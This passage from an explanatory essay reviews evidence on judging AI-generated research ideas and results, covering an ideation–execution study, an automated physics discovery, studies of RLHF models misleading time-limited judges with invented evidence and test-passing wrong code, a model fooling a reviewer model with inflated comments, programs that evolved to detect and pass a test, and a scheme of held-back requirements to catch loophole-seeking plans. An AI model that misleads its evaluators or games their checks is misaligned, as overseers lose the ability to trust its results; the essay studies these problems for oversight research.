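Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the topics that researcher had chosen. People had written 19 of these ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers about it. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether a person or the AI had thought of each idea.

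| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended slightly behind. That final difference is not statistically significant with only 43 projects, but the larger fall in their scores is.

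Luck explains a little of the decline. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for all AI ideas, so some decline was likely, but the actual decline was almost 1.9 points. Six of the AI proposals had also included evaluations by human experts or native speakers, which had impressed reviewers, and the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluations to save time and money. Leaving out those six proposals did not change the conclusions.

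Most of the fall in scores seems to have come from the difference in what reviewers could see. Those who read only a proposal tended to assume the method would work, and some wrote that a good score depended on that. Those who read the finished paper saw weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did hardly better than just asking the model for empathy.

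The drop in novelty is harder to explain, because the proposed method had not changed. Reviewers may have recognized a familiar technique once they saw it in use, or a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of everything else. A high novelty score for a proposal was poor evidence that experts would still find it novel after the work was done. Scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that looked more exciting as proposals tended to look less exciting afterward. A research manager who funded the proposals with the best reviews would have favored the AI ideas without any benefit.

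These were small projects about prompting, and the model is now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how good today's AI ideas are. The experts' difficulty in judging an untested proposal is less likely to have changed.

### Ten dimensions where nine seemed the limit

Experts can also mistake a discovery for an error. In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a physicist in Vienna, was using a program called Melvin to design experiments with entangled photons, which share a single quantum state. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) describes how Melvin searches for experimental setups and adds useful groups of components to its own toolbox. Melvin worked with virtual versions of the laboratory's crystals, beam splitters and holograms, and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce.

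Each setup began with two crystals. A crystal sometimes emits a pair of photons when a laser shines on it. Here the photons in each pair were entangled in three dimensions, meaning that the entanglement involved three distinguishable states of each photon. One pair from each crystal makes four photons. Detecting one serves as a signal, which leaves three for the experiment. Krenn expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, from combining the three states of one pair with the three of the other. Melvin returned a setup in which one photon was entangled with the other two in ten dimensions.

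A tenth dimension looked like a bug, but Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) explain where it came from in *Entanglement by Path Identity*. Four photons can appear when each crystal produces one pair, or when either crystal produces two pairs and the other none. Nothing in the setup records which of the three happened, so the quantum state contains all of them. The limit of nine is right when each crystal produces one pair, but Melvin had found an arrangement that also used the other two possibilities.

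The team then tested this explanation by letting Melvin combine crystals in this way explicitly and removing other components, including the beam splitters. Melvin still found high-dimensional entangled states. When they restricted it to the simplest case, photons polarized either horizontally or vertically, it also found a solution, which was simple enough for them to see the general principle.

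Four crystals and four paths illustrate the principle. Crystals 1 and 2 emit horizontally polarized pairs, and crystals 3 and 4 emit vertically polarized pairs. The team arranged the paths so that each receives exactly one photon only if crystals 1 and 2 emit pairs together or crystals 3 and 4 do. Any other combination of two emissions leaves a path empty and is not counted. The four counted photons are therefore either all horizontal or all vertical. There is no record of which, so they are entangled even though no crystal emitted an entangled pair. The usual method starts with entangled pairs and needs a beam splitter to remove the record of where each photon came from.

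Physicists had overlapped photon paths from two crystals as early as 1991, but according to Krenn and colleagues, nobody had investigated this as a way to generate entanglement. A Vienna group later used the method in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019).

A filter that discarded every result above nine dimensions would have discarded this one. The team could safely keep it because a strange result in a simulator harms nothing, and because they knew the physics of every component and could trace the extra dimension to its source. But this is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how many impossible-looking results from such programs turn out to be ordinary bugs.

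### Training on approval

Unlike Krenn's program, an AI trained on human approval is rewarded for impressing its judges. The robot hand described earlier, which only appeared to hold an object, was trained this way. OpenAI's researchers showed a person two short clips of the robot at a time, filmed from a single camera angle, and asked which looked closer to success. The training system inferred a reward from these choices. In a passage quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the researchers wrote that their algorithm was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct. They added visual cues to give the same judges better information, which was easier than finding better judges.

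In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect in text and code. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on approval. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. Paid judges had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and ten minutes to decide whether a program was. They could run the program on their own tests.

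Judges approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences.

| Task | Judges' errors, before training | After | Wrong work accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
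| Passages, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on passages both times and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But that model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

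The judges had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so the judges had to rely on the argument. Experts with a week to check an answer would surely do better, though the study didn't test how much.

### What a second team found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this training. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. The model being trained could therefore seldom determine the right answer, and the reward models could score an argument only by how good it sounded.

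Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup that used the general reward model and switched to a newer language model that could fit the whole text. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original. When they truncated the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two experiments or the human study. They also found that the original code truncated about a third of the programming problems.

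The new result removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary training on approval makes models misleading. The human error rates still hold, because real people judged those answers and accepted more of the wrong ones. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when approval is no longer connected to the truth. This happened by accident here, but an expert who has to approve an idea too new for anyone to check is in the same position.

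### AI reviewers

An AI could help such an expert or replace one, but the early results were poor. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the best AI judge matched the experts' ranking 53.3 percent of the time, and others scored between 43 and 52 percent, all close to guessing. The same judge had picked the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time from pairs of conference submissions that the researchers had rewritten as proposals. Its success at sorting past papers was therefore weak evidence that it could sort new ideas.

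*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites two findings from 2025. Bavaresco and others found that AI judges' reliability varies a lot between tasks, so people have to validate them on each one. Shin and others (not the Go researchers) found that AI-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. This suggests that an AI reviewer should be more useful for finding flaws in a surprising result than for judging the value of its novelty. Si's reviewers had roughly the opposite weakness, since they rewarded novelty and paid little attention to feasibility. It seems sensible to have AI reviewers look for flaws and experts judge novelty, but neither study tested that arrangement.

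AI reviewers can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle needed. The first model began adding comments describing its simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before the second model saw the code. Human reviewers could take the same precaution by judging a result before reading the AI's account of why it is good.

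AI can answer narrower questions well. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened passage still contained the answer, a tedious job for a person. A reader of their work later asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code, and it also found the shortened inputs. It listed other possible bugs, which the reader had not checked.

### Explanations, repeat experiments and trials

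An explanation of why a surprising result works is good evidence if it leads to a test that could have failed. Krenn's team ran such a test by removing components. An explanation that only sounds right is much weaker evidence, and may be no evidence at all if it comes from a system trained to sound right. Requiring an explanation would also block a good idea like Move 37 until somebody could explain it.

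Repeating the experiment catches other errors, but only if the second team changes something. Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code unchanged and got the original result, faults included. They became suspicious because their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. A team that stopped when the numbers matched would have counted this as a successful replication. Rebuilding the experiment was slow, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days. Outsiders found the faults in Sakana's fast kernels much sooner, because anyone with a suitable chip could time them.

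A small trial was the most informative check in the study of research ideas, and the most expensive. Carrying out one idea cost about $2,660 in pay (103 hours at $20, plus a $600 bonus), while three reviews of a proposal cost $75. This gives research groups a reason to run short pilot studies before making a large commitment. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict which ideas will work, and this would cost even less. But an AI trained to score well with that model could learn to produce ideas that the model rates highly but that don't work.

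Trials are suitable only when people can undo or easily bear the damage. A failed prompting method wastes a few weeks, but a failed change to a tokamak could end the experiments altogether. Trials also detect only the effects that people measure, so the plasma controller that strained its coils would have passed if people had measured only the plasma.

### Keeping some tests back

Another precaution is to judge a system by requirements it was never given. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this for AI plans in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025). Machine-learning researchers routinely keep some data out of training to check whether a model has learned the real pattern or only memorized its examples. Similarly, in Gillen's scheme, designers describe what they want in several overlapping ways, give the AI only some of the descriptions, and check its plans against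 the rest, treating a failure as a warning.

In one of Gillen's examples, an AI has to put hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes. The designers hold back other requirements. The building's energy and water use should stay normal, there should be no loud noises, and the people nearby should spend about as much money as usual. A plan to pay a stranger $500 to sprint over from a café meets the stated goal but violates the spending requirement. The designers then know that the goal they wrote is flawed, even though nobody had thought to forbid paying strangers.

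The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows why the tests must differ in kind from those used in training. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The judges also wrote simple tests, and the model's wrong programs often passed them all. The benchmark's full set, about 34 tests per problem, showed that the programs had not improved.

A commenter on Gillen's post objected that people call a plan clever when they like how it turned out and a loophole when they don't, so a system that blocks one will block the other. Gillen replied that a loophole is different because it exploits a gap between the stated goal and the true one, and that an alarm that checks only for things people truly want will not go off for a good plan. This answer works for only some of the requirements in Gillen's coffee example. It works for avoiding loud noise, which nobody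 wants, but not for using the kettle in the kitchen, which is only how people expect coffee to be made. An alarm that checks for the kettle would go off even if the AI got a better cup from a machine down the hall. The commenter made the same distinction, and Gillen agreed that the post had perhaps included too many requirements based on how people expect the task to be done.

Gillen also explains that the scheme can fail if designers keep rewriting the goal until a plan passes, because the alarms then become part of the training. If a bad plan has a 10 percent chance of passing undetected, the chance that at least one gets through in ten independent attempts is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The commenter proposed treating an alarm as a failure of the whole design process, and pointed to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1986 account of the space shuttle's software. A separate group tested the finished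 programs as a hostile customer might. The shuttle program treated any error found at that stage as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman wrote that such errors had been found only about six times.

A test can lose its value even if the system doesn't understand it. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2001 experiment on self-copying computer programs. The researchers wanted to prevent any mutation that made the programs copy themselves faster, so they tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Only programs that passed the test survived, so evolution had in effect trained them to pass it.

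Gillen says the main flaw is that a more capable system could work out that a test exists. A planner that knows about the alarms will look for ways around them. Gillen proposes giving the AI a conditional goal of pursuing the task if the stated goal is correct and shutting down otherwise. To find out whether the stated goal is correct, the AI would simulate a planner that has only that goal and doesn't know about the alarms, then check that planner's proposal against them. The AI should also value shutting down more than finishing the task, so that if it ever rigged the check, it would do so in favor of shutting down.

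Nobody has shown how to build such a goal into a real system, and the scheme depends on keeping the simulated planner ignorant, which may be difficult. In 2024 Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings hidden among documents on programming and startups. The model found it and added that somebody might have inserted the sentence to test whether it was paying attention.
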